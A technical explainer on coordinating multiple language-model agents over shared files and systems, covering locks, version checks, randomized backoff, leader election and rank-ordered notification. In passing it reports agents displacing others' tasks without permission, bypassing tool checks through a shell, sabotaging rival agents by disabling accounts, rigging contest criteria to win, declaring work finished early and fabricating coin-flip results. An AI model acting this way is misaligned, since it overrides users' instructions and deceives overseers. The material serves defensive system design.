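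Locks that programs can ignore are *advisory*. Burrows explains that Chubby's locks were made advisory because developers already wrote their programs to check that they held the right lock, and because administrators sometimes needed to access locked files. A language-model agent has no such built-in check, so the tool that writes to the artifact should reject any write without a valid lock.

Zhu and colleagues compared instructions with enforcement in 60 scenarios where an agent's new task conflicted with a healthy task already running, for example because both needed the same file or network port. When prompted to preserve existing work, the agent still displaced the running task without permission in 73.3% of trials. It never did so when LeaseGuard checked every action. Both tasks succeeded in 91.7% of trials with LeaseGuard and 21.7% with the prompt. LeaseGuard often achieved this by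 offering the agent an alternative, such as a different file or port. The study used two very small models, and larger ones would probably follow the prompt more often.

In this experiment, a plain lock that only made agents take turns delayed the harmful action but didn't prevent it, because nothing recorded that the running task still needed the resource. Banning whole types of action protected running tasks but stopped most new tasks from succeeding.

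Developers can build locking into an editing tool so that agents don't have to handle locks themselves. The agent lists the files it may change and those it relies on. The tool locks these files in a fixed order and only then returns their current contents. It renews the leases while the agent works, attaches the fencing tokens to each write, and releases the locks when the session ends, even if the agent crashes. If the agent needs another file that comes before one already locked, the tool makes the agent start again with the longer list.

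This works only if agents have no other way to write. An agent with an unrestricted command line can change a file without using the editing tool, perhaps after the tool has rejected its write. Running commands directly in a privileged shell also bypasses LeaseGuard. File permissions should therefore block changes made outside the tool.

### Opposed instructions under a lock

Locks can't settle a conflict in which one agent wants a timeout of 30 seconds and another wants 60. Each agent locks the setting, changes it to its own value and releases the lock, so the two keep undoing each other's changes. The run is still serializable, because the agents act one after another.

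One agent could end the revert war over the timeout by never releasing its lock, but the timeout's value would then depend on which agent acquired the lock first. LeaseGuard also favours the running task unless the new one has explicit permission to displace it. Granting that permission for the timeout means deciding which instruction should take priority.

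## Checking versions, retrying and backing off

A lock makes other agents wait even when their edits would not have conflicted. A *version check* lets every agent work without waiting, and rejects a write only if the artifact has changed since the writer read it. Database researchers call this optimistic concurrency control, and Cursor switched to it after its locks failed. The method works well when agents rarely need the same material. When they often need the same material, each rejection can waste minutes of an agent's work, and a slow agent may never finish.

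### How the check works

Suppose a settings file is at version 7. The check goes as follows:

1. An agent reads the file and receives its contents and the number 7.
2. The agent works out its change and submits it with the number 7.
3. If the file is still at version 7, the storage system saves the change and raises the number to 8. It compares and writes in a single step, so no other write can come in between.
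4. If the number has changed, the system rejects the write, and the agent reads the file again and starts over.

The version check prevents lost updates. To also prevent agents from acting on stale views, it has to cover every file the agent relied on. In the name-swapping example, each agent writes only to its own file, so a check on that file alone would accept both writes and the names would still swap. If the check covers both files, the system accepts the first write and rejects the second. The second agent then rereads the files, finds that the names match, and stops.

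*Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes STORM, which uses this wider check for coding agents in a shared folder. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four coding agents, STORM passed an average of 82.5% of each project's tests on Commit0-Lite, compared with 66.4% for a single agent and 63.8% for agents in separate worktrees. With Qwen 3.6 Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, STORM also beat worktrees, but its average was slightly below a single agent's.

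The version check accounts for only part of the gain with Claude. STORM also has agents write a short comment above each edit explaining its purpose. Without these comments, the average fell from 82.5% to 70.9%.

A wider check also rejects more writes. If an agent has read 50 files, and each has an independent 1% chance of changing before the agent writes, the chance of a rejection is about 39%. Many of these changes won't matter to the agent's task. STORM even rejects a write if another agent has edited an unrelated function in the same file. It can't block changes that agents make through the command line, but it can detect them afterwards.

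### Why retries can keep failing

If each agent submits all its changes in one step, a rejection means that another agent has succeeded, so the group makes progress, but a slow agent may starve. Suppose other agents change a file at random moments, $\lambda$ times a minute on average. An attempt that takes $d$ minutes then succeeds with probability $e^{-\lambda d}$. If the file changes every five minutes on average, a ten-minute attempt succeeds only 14% of the time, so the agent needs about seven attempts. A twenty-minute attempt succeeds 2% of the time, so the agent needs about 55.

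Livelock can occur when agents write one file at a time and undo their work after a rejection. Suppose two agents must edit the same two files, and the system checks only the file an agent is writing. Agent 1 changes the first file while agent 2 changes the second. Each then tries to write to the other file, and the system rejects both writes because those files have changed. Both agents restore the files they edited and start again. If they keep the same pace, neither ever finishes. Submitting both files in one step prevents this, because the first submission always succeeds.

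Retrying immediately is especially wasteful in larger groups. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) tested version checks on agents that all wanted to change the same retail order. The check rejected three writes per run with four agents and seven with eight, consistent with one agent succeeding and the rest failing. If eight agents kept retrying in step, with one succeeding in each round, they would make 36 attempts to complete eight tasks.

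### Waiting a random time

*Backoff* means waiting before a retry. In exponential backoff with random jitter, an agent that has failed $k$ times draws its waiting time uniformly from the range

$$0 \quad\text{to}\quad \min(\text{cap},\, b \cdot 2^k),$$

where $b$ sets the initial range and the cap limits the longest wait. The random draw, or jitter, separates agents that failed at the same moment. The range doubles because an agent doesn't know how many others are competing, and a larger group needs more time to spread out.

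The idea comes from Hawaii's ALOHA network, whose terminals shared a radio channel in the early 1970s. When two terminals transmitted at once, they garbled each other's messages, so each waited a random time before sending again. Ethernet applied the idea to computers on a shared cable and widened the range of possible waits after repeated collisions. In the standard version, the range doubles after each of the first ten collisions, and the sender gives up after 16 attempts.

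The name-swapping example shows why randomness helps. Suppose there is no version check and each agent independently acts with probability 1/2 in each round. Both agents act in a quarter of rounds, which swaps the names, and neither acts in another quarter. In the other half, exactly one acts and the names match. The swapping therefore ends after two rounds on average, and has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of lasting more than ten.

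Two identical deterministic agents that act at the same moments would never end a livelock, because each always does the same as the other. *LoopBench* (2025), which tests how agents in a ring choose different colours from their neighbours, poses the same problem. It leaves out simple deterministic rules because they provably fail when every agent's position looks the same.

### How long the delays should be

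For language-model agents, the delays have to match the length of the task. Two tasks of $d$ minutes that start at random moments within a longer window of $W$ minutes overlap with probability $1-(1-d/W)^2$, by the same calculation as for reads and writes earlier. The table applies this formula to five-minute tasks, with $b$ set to five minutes and a cap of 40 minutes. It assumes both agents have just failed and start waiting at the same time.

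| Failures so far | Longest wait | Average wait | Chance of overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 minutes | 5 minutes | 75% |
| 2 | 20 minutes | 10 minutes | 44% |
| 3 or more | 40 minutes | 20 minutes | 23% |

Retry delays designed for networks are far too short for agent tasks that take minutes. When a tool call failed in tests by Mohammadi and colleagues, their system waited 50 milliseconds at first and never more than one second. That is reasonable for a brief network fault, but two five-minute tasks that start within a second of each other always overlap.

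Long delays save model calls but slow the agents down. To reduce the chance of overlap to 10%, the agents would have to choose random delays from a 97-minute window and would wait about 49 minutes on average. With a lock, the second agent would wait at most five minutes for the first to finish. Backoff is therefore more useful when agents can't share a lock, or when conflicts are rare. With a version check and only two agents, the agent whose edit was rejected can usually retry at once, because the other has just finished.

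### Making retries cheaper and safer

A database can repeat a rejected transaction in milliseconds, but an agent may have to repeat minutes of reasoning. Yang and colleagues suggest that a system could interrupt an agent as soon as another agent's edit makes its information out of date. If that happens two minutes into a ten-minute attempt, stopping immediately saves eight minutes. The drawback is that the system may interrupt an agent over an edit that turns out not to matter.

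They also recommend telling a rejected agent what changed, rather than just telling it to retry. STORM sends the file's current contents, the changes made since the agent last read it, and a list of other files that have changed. If another agent has only renamed a function, the rejected agent can update the name and keep the rest of its work. A shorter retry is also more likely to succeed. In the earlier example, where the file changes every five minutes on average, cutting a retry from ten minutes to one raises its chance of success from 14% to 82%.

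Retries can also repeat actions that nobody can undo, such as sending an email. Mohammadi and colleagues designed Atomix to hold these actions back until an attempt succeeds. It records what an agent reads and changes, and makes the results final only after earlier work on the same resources has finished. If something the agent read has since changed, Atomix cancels the attempt, undoes what it can, and has the agent start again. In 500 trials that should not have sent an email, Atomix sent none, while a system that restored an earlier checkpoint and ran the steps again sent 200.

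Atomix also prevented conflicting changes when four agents worked on the same order. Without coordination, each run had about five conflicts. Removing only the rule that restarts agents with stale views brought nearly all of them back, so Atomix still depends on retries. Retries would take much longer with real coding agents, since the model calls in one of the tests lasted only about 0.7 seconds.

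Developers have to tell Atomix which resources each tool uses. When the researchers deliberately made these descriptions too narrow, there were 66 conflicts in 200 trials. Descriptions that were too broad caused no conflicts but let fewer agents work at once.

### Why the model should not choose the delay

Copies of the same model often make the same choice, as the players in DPBench did. In *Theory of Scene*, Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked two copies of a model to collect eight objects. On each turn, both copies chose an object at the same time, and they collected nothing if they chose the same one. When the model always picked its most probable output, the pair never completed the task. After each collision, both copies changed their choice in the same way and collided again. Labelling one copy "Leader" and the other "Follower" did not help by itself.

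Random choices would help, but not reliably. If both agents choose uniformly, they pick different objects with probability 7/8 when eight remain, 5/6 with six, 3/4 with four and 1/2 with two. The product, 27%, is their chance of finishing without a collision, and Yuan and colleagues proved that no other shared set of probabilities does better. When the prompt also told agents to work out how to divide the objects and take the share matching their label, they finished within ten turns in 99.3% of trials. A clear rule for dividing the work is therefore better than randomness when the agents have distinct labels.

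Telling agents that they are copies of each other can make them coordinate worse. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which one player sees a cat or a dog and the other has to guess which. The first player can either remove a wall to reveal the animal, which carries a penalty, or signal with a lamp, which doesn't. Removing the wall is safer because the players have not agreed what the lamp means. GPT-5.2 removed the wall about 75% of the time, but only about 5% of the time when told that its partner was an identical copy. Instead, it turned on the lamp whichever animal it saw, so its partner could not tell from the lamp which animal it was. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) likewise found that knowing the other player is a copy can lead to worse results in games where the two must act differently.

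Language models are also poor at choosing randomly. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, asked GPT-4o for random choices 200 times in each of several formats. It chose 42 in 78% of requests for a number from 1 to 100, 7 in 97% of requests for a number from 1 to 10, and heads in 85% of coin flips. When told not to pick 42, it mostly picked 37. Explaining the bias or asking for step-by-step reasoning did not fix it. Five other model families also had favourite numbers.

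With these figures, two copies that each chose a delay from one to ten minutes would both choose seven minutes about 94% of the time. If the copies in the name-swapping example flipped coins to decide whether to act, exactly one would act in only about a quarter of rounds, so the swapping would last four rounds on average instead of two.

In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Ansari (2026) traced much of this bias to instruction tuning, the training that teaches models to follow requests. Ansari calculated the exact probability of each number for 15 pairs of models, before and after this training. In every pair, the tuned model chose numbers less evenly. One tuned model, asked for a number from 1 to 30, chose 17 with a probability that rounded to 100%. Two ordinary software random number generators passed the same test almost perfectly.

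The bias can also depend on the language of the prompt. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), Kimi K2.5 chose fairly evenly among the whole numbers from −10 to 10 when asked in English, but gave the same number every time when asked in Chinese. A model asked to simulate a random process may not actually do so. A log in *Flipping Against All Odds* (2025) shows Llama 3.1 making up the results of three coin flips and then using them to choose its answer.

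The program that runs the agent should therefore draw the delay from the operating system's random number generator and do the waiting itself. If it uses its own generator, each agent needs a different seed (the starting value that determines the sequence), because two agents with the same seed would draw identical delays.

### Keeping slow agents from starving

Random delays don't guarantee that a slow agent will ever finish. Designers of transactional memory, which lets parts of a program change shared memory without locks, faced the same problem. They use a *contention manager* to decide which of two conflicting transactions continues.

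One approach gives priority to the older transaction. In the Greedy manager, which Guerraoui, Herlihy and Pochon proposed in 2005, a transaction gets a timestamp when it first starts and keeps it through every restart. New transactions always have later timestamps, so a transaction that keeps failing eventually becomes the oldest and wins its conflicts. For agents, the timestamp should belong to the task, so that the task keeps its priority when a new session takes over. Old tasks also need a time limit, because an agent that hangs could otherwise block the rest.

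Another manager, Karma, gives priority to the transaction that has done more work, including work lost in earlier attempts. For language-model agents, work could be measured by the number of tokens spent on the task. This would protect an agent that has reasoned for 40 minutes from one that started two minutes ago, but it could also favor an agent that repeats the same steps without making progress.

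STORM uses a simpler method. After rejecting an agent's write, it briefly reserves the file for that agent, so that two agents don't keep invalidating each other's work. The reservation has to last long enough for the agent to revise its change. The experiments did not test how much the reservation contributed.

A retry limit can prevent endless attempts. When Kung and Robinson proposed optimistic concurrency control for databases in 1981, they suggested that a transaction that kept failing should get exclusive access for its next attempt. After three rejections, an agent could similarly lock the files it needs. In the earlier example, where a ten-minute attempt succeeds 14% of the time, about 65% of tasks would reach that limit. The agent would then finish on its fourth attempt instead of needing about seven on average.

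### When every write passes the check

None of these methods can end a conflict between instructions. In the revert war over the timeout, agent 1 reads version 7 and changes the value to 30, creating version 8. Agent 2 then reads version 8 and changes the value to 60, creating version 9. Each agent has read the latest version before it writes, so the check accepts every write. Backoff and retry limits never take effect, because they apply only to rejected writes.

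A developer could make agents back off whenever they find their change undone. This would slow the war but not end it. With a cap of 40 minutes, the waits would eventually average 20 minutes, and the timeout would still change about 72 times a day. With a cap of four hours, it would change about 12 times a day, so rarely that a monitor with a half-hour window would probably miss the war.

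## Electing a leader or appointing a planner

Locks and version checks control when an agent may write, but not whose version should stay. A *leader* is the one agent or process whose decisions the others must accept in a dispute. Developers can appoint a leader in advance, or the group can elect one and replace it if it crashes. Either method can end a conflict of timing, but a conflict of instruction ends only if the agents that lose the decision also stop editing.

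### How rival proposers block each other

Paxos is a method for getting a group of computers to agree on one value even if some of them crash. In *Paxos Made Simple* (Lamport, 2001), proposers suggest values and acceptors vote on them. The group has chosen a value once a majority of acceptors has accepted the same proposal.

Every proposal has a unique number, and a proposer works in two steps. It first asks the acceptors to promise to ignore proposals with lower numbers. If a majority promises, it asks them to accept its value. If any of them has already accepted a value, the proposer must instead put forward the accepted value with the highest proposal number, so the group can't choose two different values.

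Two proposers can keep each other from ever finishing:

1. Proposer P asks for promises for proposal 1, and the acceptors promise.
2. Proposer Q asks for promises for proposal 2, and the acceptors promise.
3. P asks the acceptors to accept its value under number 1. They ignore the request because they have promised to ignore anything below 2.
4. P starts again with number 3, and the acceptors promise.
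5. Q asks the acceptors to accept its value under number 2. They ignore the request, and Q starts again with number 4.

This is pure livelock, because every message arrives and every computer follows the rules, yet the group never chooses a value. The conflict is one of timing, since either value would do and the loop ends as soon as one proposer completes both steps without interruption. Lamport's remedy is to elect a leader and let only the leader make proposals. If the election goes wrong and two computers act as leader, they may delay each other, but the group still can't choose two values.

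### Why no election is certain to finish

Electing a leader is a problem of agreement. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* (1985) that no deterministic protocol can guarantee agreement in an asynchronous system if even one process may crash. In such a system, processes and messages can be arbitrarily slow, and the processes have no synchronised clocks and no way to detect a crash. The theorem holds even if every message eventually arrives intact and the processes only have to choose between 0 and 1.

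The proof shows that the group can stay undecided forever, meaning that both outcomes always remain possible. It has two parts:

- **The group can start undecided.** Suppose instead that every starting position fixed the outcome. There would then be two positions that differ in only one process's input but lead to different outcomes. If that process stays silent, the others can't tell the two positions apart, so they would decide the same way in both, which is a contradiction.
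- **The group can remain undecided.** From any undecided state, and for any message waiting to arrive, there is some order of events in which the message arrives and the group is still undecided. Repeating this for each process in turn delivers every message without ever producing a decision.

The underlying difficulty is that a crashed process looks the same as a slow one. Likewise, a language-model agent that has been silent for 40 minutes may have crashed or may still be working. Fischer and colleagues point out that their theorem still allows practical solutions under more realistic assumptions about timing, or if a protocol only has to finish with probability 1.

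### Random timeouts in Raft

Raft, a widely used alternative to Paxos, uses timeouts and random delays to elect a leader. *In Search of an Understandable Consensus Algorithm* (Ongaro and Ousterhout, 2014) explains that the leader regularly sends the other servers short messages called heartbeats. If a server receives no heartbeat within a time chosen at random from a range such as 150 to 300 milliseconds, it stands for election. It starts a new numbered *term*, votes for itself and asks the others for their votes. Each server has one vote per term, and the winner needs a majority of all servers, so no term can have two leaders. If the votes split, the candidates wait another random time and try again.

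This usually works because one server wakes up well before the rest. Suppose $n$ servers choose their waits uniformly from a range of width $w$, and a candidate needs time $b$ to reach the others. The earliest server has a head start of at least $b$ with probability

$$(1-b/w)^n.$$

With four surviving servers, a range of 150 milliseconds and a $b$ of 15 milliseconds, the probability of such a head start is about 66%. The chance of three rounds in a row without one is about 4%.

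Ongaro and Ousterhout tested this by repeatedly crashing the leader of a five-server group under conditions that encouraged split votes. When every server waited the same time, elections consistently took more than 10 seconds. Adding 5 milliseconds of randomness reduced the median time without a leader to 287 milliseconds. With 50 milliseconds of randomness, the longest of 1,000 trials took 513 milliseconds. An endless series of split votes is still possible, as the theorem requires, but extremely unlikely.

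Raft's timeouts have to be about ten times as long as a message takes. If a language model had to answer each heartbeat itself and took 45 seconds, the median for a Claude Code turn, the timeout would have to be at least seven and a half minutes. A single 45-minute turn would still trigger an unnecessary election. The program that runs the agent should therefore handle the election, as with lease renewals. Developers who run all their agents on one machine can usually skip the election and name a leader in the settings.

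### Whether language-model agents agree by themselves

Raft and Paxos elect a leader but don't evaluate the quality of its decisions. A language model or a person has to make choices that require judgement, such as which of two program designs to use. Experiments suggest that letting agents discuss who should lead is unreliable, though developers may be tempted to do it because electing a leader is easy to confuse with making those choices.

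In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) gave groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents a task in which no agent had a reason to prefer one outcome over another. Each agent started with a random number from 0 to 50, and the group had to settle on one of those numbers. In every round, the agents saw one another's proposals and reasons, proposed a number and voted on whether to stop. A run ended when two-thirds voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

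In 600 runs without malicious agents, the groups reached valid agreement 41.6% of the time. The rate was 46.6% for groups of four and 33.3% for groups of sixteen. Most failed runs timed out before the group agreed, and agreement on an invalid number was rare. The larger model, Qwen3-14B, succeeded in 67.4% of runs, and the smaller, Qwen3-8B, in 15.8%. Merely mentioning that malicious agents might exist reduced the larger model's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%.

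A few lines of ordinary code could solve this task in one round by having every agent take the smallest number, since each agent sees all the numbers. The models had no such rule and had to reach agreement through discussion. In an earlier study, *Multi-Agent Consensus Seeking via Large Language Models* (2023), agents usually agreed on a number, but some groups oscillated continuously. In other cases, one agent refused to move and the rest gradually gave way, which in effect made the most stubborn agent the leader.

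A simple rule in software can help agents agree much more reliably. In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) asked 15 agents using a small Llama model to agree on a number from 0 to 50. Without malicious agents, the agents succeeded in 60–90% of runs, depending on the settings. In one comparison, removing the six highest and six lowest proposals before each agent saw them raised the success rate from 60% to 100%, probably because the agents saw only the few proposals in the middle.

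Agents also have trouble with elections. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) asked groups of 9, 12 or 25 agents to elect a leader with at least 75% of the votes within 20 rounds. The groups mixed several model families, such as Qwen and Gemma. When agents could see which family each member belonged to, they split into factions by family. Elections took about 1.4 times as many rounds, and the success rate fell by 4% in groups of nine and by about 15% in larger ones.

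When the researchers shuffled the labels or replaced them with colours, the factions still followed the labels, so the models were not simply recognising their own style. Del Giudice and colleagues recommend hiding model names from the agents but keeping them available to the software that manages the group.

These three recent experiments used fairly small open models, and stronger models would probably agree more often. Even so, there is little reason to rely on models for an election that software can complete in less than a second.

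### What a leader adds when it judges the content

A leader can help even when the agents could vote on the question directly. *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership* (2026) compared simulated groups with and without elected leaders in a setting where everyone does best by cooperating. Groups with leaders had 55.4% higher welfare on average and survived more than twice as long.

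A leader can collect information scattered across the group. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two investments. The facts all four knew favoured the worse option, and the facts that favoured the better one were divided among them. After a discussion, groups using Claude Mythos 5 voted for the better option about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups using other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. A leader in an editing dispute should therefore see both agents' full instructions and reasons, rather than just their preferred values.

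A leader may also contradict itself. If it chooses a timeout of 60 with probability 0.7 each time it considers the dispute from scratch, two consecutive decisions will differ 42% of the time. These reversals could keep the revert war going. To prevent this, the leader should record each decision and reopen it only when there is new information.

Raft has a similar safeguard for changes of leader. A server does not vote for a candidate whose record is less up to date than its own, so a new leader always has every decision the group has made final. A new leading agent should likewise receive the record of past decisions, or it may unknowingly reverse them.

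### Cursor's planners and workers

After its locks failed, Cursor switched to version checks, which Lin describes as simpler and more robust. But with no hierarchy, the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. No agent took responsibility for the whole project, and work continued for long periods without progress.

Cursor then gave the agents different roles, which took several attempts. Lin explains that in one early design, a planner wrote the whole plan and an executor directed the workers. The slowest worker held up the rest, and the plan couldn't adapt to new problems. In the next design, a single agent handled planning and execution, reviewed code and merged changes. This agent stopped at random, did the workers' tasks itself and declared the project finished too early, apparently because it had too many jobs.

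In the final design, a root planner is responsible for the whole project but writes no code. It can hand parts to subplanners, which can divide them further. Each worker takes one task, completes it in its own copy of the code and reports to the planner that requested it. Workers don't communicate with one another. Hundreds of workers ran at once to build a web browser, and the system peaked at about 1,000 commits an hour. Cursor was also refining its prompts, so the new structure may not explain all of the improvement.

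At first, Cursor also had an integrator, an agent that checked and merged everyone's work. It became a bottleneck because hundreds of workers had to wait for it. At 1,000 commits an hour, an integrator that spent a minute on each could handle only 6% of them. Cursor removed the role and let workers resolve their own merge conflicts. A manager that merges everything, as in Geng and Neubig's experiments, is more practical for a team of four.

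Some conflict remained in the final design. Lin reports "minimal conflicts" between workers but gives no count, and says that several agents sometimes changed the same file or reorganised the same code. Cursor accepted this because the code usually stabilised soon afterwards. When Cursor had earlier required every commit to be completely correct, one small mistake could stop the whole system, and many agents overwrote each other's work while trying to fix it. Without that rule, the error rate stayed low and steady. Lin suggests a final round of fixes before release.

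This tolerance suits only agents that share a goal, since opposing instructions would keep the code from settling.

A planner can be an ordinary program instead of a language model. Muku wrote one that gives each file to the first task that lists it and keeps other tasks away from that file. The changes combined successfully in all nine scripted scenarios with this planner, in four when agents only received warnings, and in one without coordination. But people had to list each task's files by hand. Deciding what the tasks should be, as Cursor's planners did, still requires judgement.

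### Making the decision last

If a leader decides that the disputed timeout should be 60, the agent instructed to keep it at 30 will still change it back. To stop this, someone has to change that agent's instructions or remove its write access.

Anthropic tested what happens when agents with contradictory orders have no leader. It told three copies of a model to rewrite the same Python program, each in a different language, without telling them about each other. It ran the test 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. The agents soon began sabotaging each other, for example by disabling accounts and stopping each other's programs.

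Some runs ended when one agent locked the others out, and some when all but one gave up. In others, the agents agreed on a truce and often asked a person to intervene. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled, whereas 98% of runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Every settlement worked by leaving at most one agent fighting. A lockout does this too, but gives control to the agent that acts fastest, whatever the users want.

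In several runs, the Mythos 5 agents held a contest to see which language performed best. In one, the agent assigned Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. Rust won, and the other agents gave up. This ended the conflict, but the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions under rules the agents had negotiated among themselves. A leader appointed by the users would have had more right to make that decision.

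Giving an agent the title of leader may not be enough. In a separate experiment, Anthropic had groups of agents build a game. In some runs, it named one agent CEO and told the rest to take assignments from it, but this made little difference to the results. Cursor's hierarchy may have worked better because its workers received only their own tasks and had no wider goal to pursue.

A leader can also spread a mistake to the whole group. Cursor's agents built their first browser on a design that could not grow into a full one, which Lin attributes to the initial instructions. A planner can pass on a contradiction in its instructions. If they require both fast responses and time for slow reports, it may give one requirement to each of two subplanners, whose workers then keep reversing each other's changes to the timeout. The planner has both requirements, so it can notice the contradiction and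 should ask a person to resolve it before assigning the work.

### Agents with different owners

Sometimes no leader has authority over all the agents. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026) studies a common case in which several programmers each send their own agent to work on the same code. Each agent is responsible only for its own programmer's request and may not know that the others exist.

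*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes three situations. If one organisation governs all the agents, it controls the whole system and can appoint a leader. If several organisations share an environment under agreed rules, none of them can impose a decision alone, so the rules would have to specify who decides. Open environments, such as the public internet, have no central authority.

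Someone usually controls who can write to a shared repository. That person or organisation can appoint a leader and reject changes that go against the leader's decisions, even if the agents belong to different companies. The agents may keep submitting those changes, since their owners have not withdrawn the instructions to make them, but the shared code will stay as the leader decided.

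## Fixing an order among agents and notifying them of changes

Developers can set an order among agents before they start, rather than have a leader decide whose version should stay once they disagree. The agents can then all work at the same time, as long as the result matches that order. CoAgent, which Lyu and colleagues at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published in June 2026, works this way. It notifies an agent of what has changed and relies on the language model to repair only the work that depended on it, whereas locks make agents wait and version checks make them start over.

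### What counts as a correct result

Like two-phase locking, CoAgent is designed to make every run *serializable*, meaning that the outcome is the same as if the agents had run one after another in some order. Lyu and colleagues require each agent to read the values it would have read at its place in that order, and every object to end up in the state it would have had if the agents had run that way.

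The agents can go in any order. In the earlier halving example, $x$ and $y$ both start at 8, agent 1 sets $x$ to half of $y$, and agent 2 sets $y$ to half of $x$. The correct results are $x = 4$ and $y = 2$ (if agent 1 goes first) or $x = 2$ and $y = 4$ (if agent 2 goes first). Neither order produces $x = 4$ and $y = 4$.

We can test whether a run is serializable by drawing an arrow from one agent to another whenever an operation by the first came before a conflicting operation by the second. Two operations conflict if they involve the same object and at least one of them is a write. If the arrows never form a cycle, the run is serializable, and the arrows give the order. The test is slightly stricter than the definition, since some runs with a cycle are also serializable.

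The earlier case of the faulty software image, which agent A repaired while agent B copied it, fails this test. B's copy of the service `geo` was a *canary*, a trial version that will later receive a small share of live traffic. Lyu and colleagues recorded these steps on a real cluster:

| Time | Action | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Start | A lists the services | A finds three to repair, including `geo` |
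| 4.5 s | B reads the image of `geo` | B sees the faulty image |
| 6.1 s | B creates the canary | The canary has the faulty image |
| 8.2 s | A repairs the three services | Only the canary is still faulty |

B read the image before A changed it, so one arrow runs from B to A. A listed the services before B added one, so another arrow runs from A to B, and the two arrows form a cycle. If the agents had run one after the other, in either order, the canary would have ended up with the correct image. If A had gone first, B would have copied the repaired service, and if B had gone first, A would have found four services to repair.

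A's final check listed the canary, but A judged it to be outside the incident. The canary had no running replicas yet, so no alarm would have gone off until the next release sent users to it.

The same kind of circle can form in code. *Tracking State Footprints* (Mraz, Şerban and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds no references to an argument and deletes its definition, while another agent sees the definition and adds a reference. The agents edit different files, so Git merges both changes without reporting a conflict, and the new reference points to the deleted definition.

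### Why notifying everyone fails

An obvious remedy is to notify every agent that has used an object whenever another agent changes it. This would have saved the canary, because B would have learned about the repaired image and copied it. But it can also keep agents working forever, which is what happened in the halving example. The table shows what each agent learns at each step:

| Step | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | $x$ | $y$ |
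|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Reads $y = 8$ | Reads $x = 8$ | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | Sets $x$ to 4 | Sets $y$ to 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | Learns that $y$ is 4, sets $x$ to 2 | Learns that $x$ is 4, sets $y$ to 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | Learns that $y$ is 2, sets $x$ to 1 | Learns that $x$ is 2, sets $y$ to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Learns that $y$ is 1, sets $x$ to 0.5 | Learns that $x$ is 1, sets $y$ to 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Every notice is accurate and each agent responds to it correctly, but each repair is also a write that invalidates the number the other agent just used. Taking turns doesn't stop the cycle. If agent 1 sets $x$ to 4 and agent 2 waits for the notice before it acts, $y$ becomes 2, then $x$ becomes 1, then $y$ becomes 0.5, and so on.

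Lyu and colleagues attribute the livelock to the lack of a fixed order between the two agents. Without one, each agent notifies the other of its changes, and neither ever has a stable number to work from.

### Sending notices in one direction

CoAgent gives every agent a rank at launch and sends notices only from lower ranks to higher ones. If agent 1 has rank 1 and agent 2 has rank 2, the halving run goes as follows:

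1. Both agents read 8.
2. Agent 1 sets $x$ to 4, and agent 2 sets $y$ to 4.
3. Agent 2 receives a notice that $x$ is now 4, so it changes $y$ to 2.
4. Agent 1 receives no notice about $y$, so both agents are done.

The result is $x = 4$ and $y = 2$, as if agent 1 had finished before agent 2 began.

Agent 1 must also not see agent 2's work. Suppose agent 2 is faster and sets $y$ to 4 before agent 1 has read it. If agent 1 then read 4, it would set $x$ to 2, and agent 2 would respond to the notice by setting $y$ to 1. Running the agents one after the other, in either order, would not give $x = 2$ and $y = 1$. CoAgent therefore shows agent 1 the original value of 8, even though the live value is 4.

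The full protocol, called Monotonic Trajectory Pre-Order, keeps a list of the writes to each object, sorted by the writer's rank. When agent $j$, with rank $\sigma_j$, reads object $o$, it receives $M(o, \sigma_j)$, the value $o$ would have after only the writes from agents of rank $\sigma_j$ or lower.

How CoAgent obtains this value depends on the object. For files and other things that take few resources to copy, it keeps a copy after every write. A list of running programs can't be copied in this way, but CoAgent can save what the list showed after every write and return an earlier version. For an arbitrary database query, it has to undo the higher-ranked writes on the live database, run the query, and notify the agents whose writes it undid. Those agents then decide whether to write again.

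Writes take effect on the live artifact at once, because a running cluster has no private copy to hold them. A write from an agent earlier in the order can therefore arrive after a later agent's write. If agent 2 has already added a line to a list when agent 1 adds one, CoAgent removes agent 2's line, adds agent 1's, and puts agent 2's back after it. If both agents set the same field instead, agent 2's value would have replaced agent 1's anyway, so CoAgent records the late write and leaves the live value unchanged.

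When a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, CoAgent adds a notice with the new value to the reader's context before the model's next step. The reader can ignore the notice, revise its work or withdraw it. CoAgent also reopens agents that had finished, and no agent can commit (make its work final) while it has unread notices. This addresses what Yang and colleagues call a stale correction, in which one agent announces a plan, another corrects it, and a third starts on the original plan before the correction arrives. Under CoAgent, the third agent might still start too early, but it would have to consider the correction before committing.

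### Why no circle can form

Under these rules, every arrow runs from a lower-ranked agent to a higher-ranked one. An agent never reads the writes of higher-ranked agents, and writes to the same object take effect in order of rank. If a lower-ranked agent changes something that a higher-ranked agent has already read, the higher-ranked agent redoes the affected work as if it had read the new value originally. As with numbered locks, the arrows can't form a cycle, because the ranks would have to keep rising and still return to where they started.

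The ranks also ensure that the run ends. The lowest-ranked agent never receives a notice, so it finishes just as it would alone. After that, nothing can disturb the agent with rank 2, so it finishes too, and so on up the ranks. A high-ranked agent may have to revise its work several times before it finishes.

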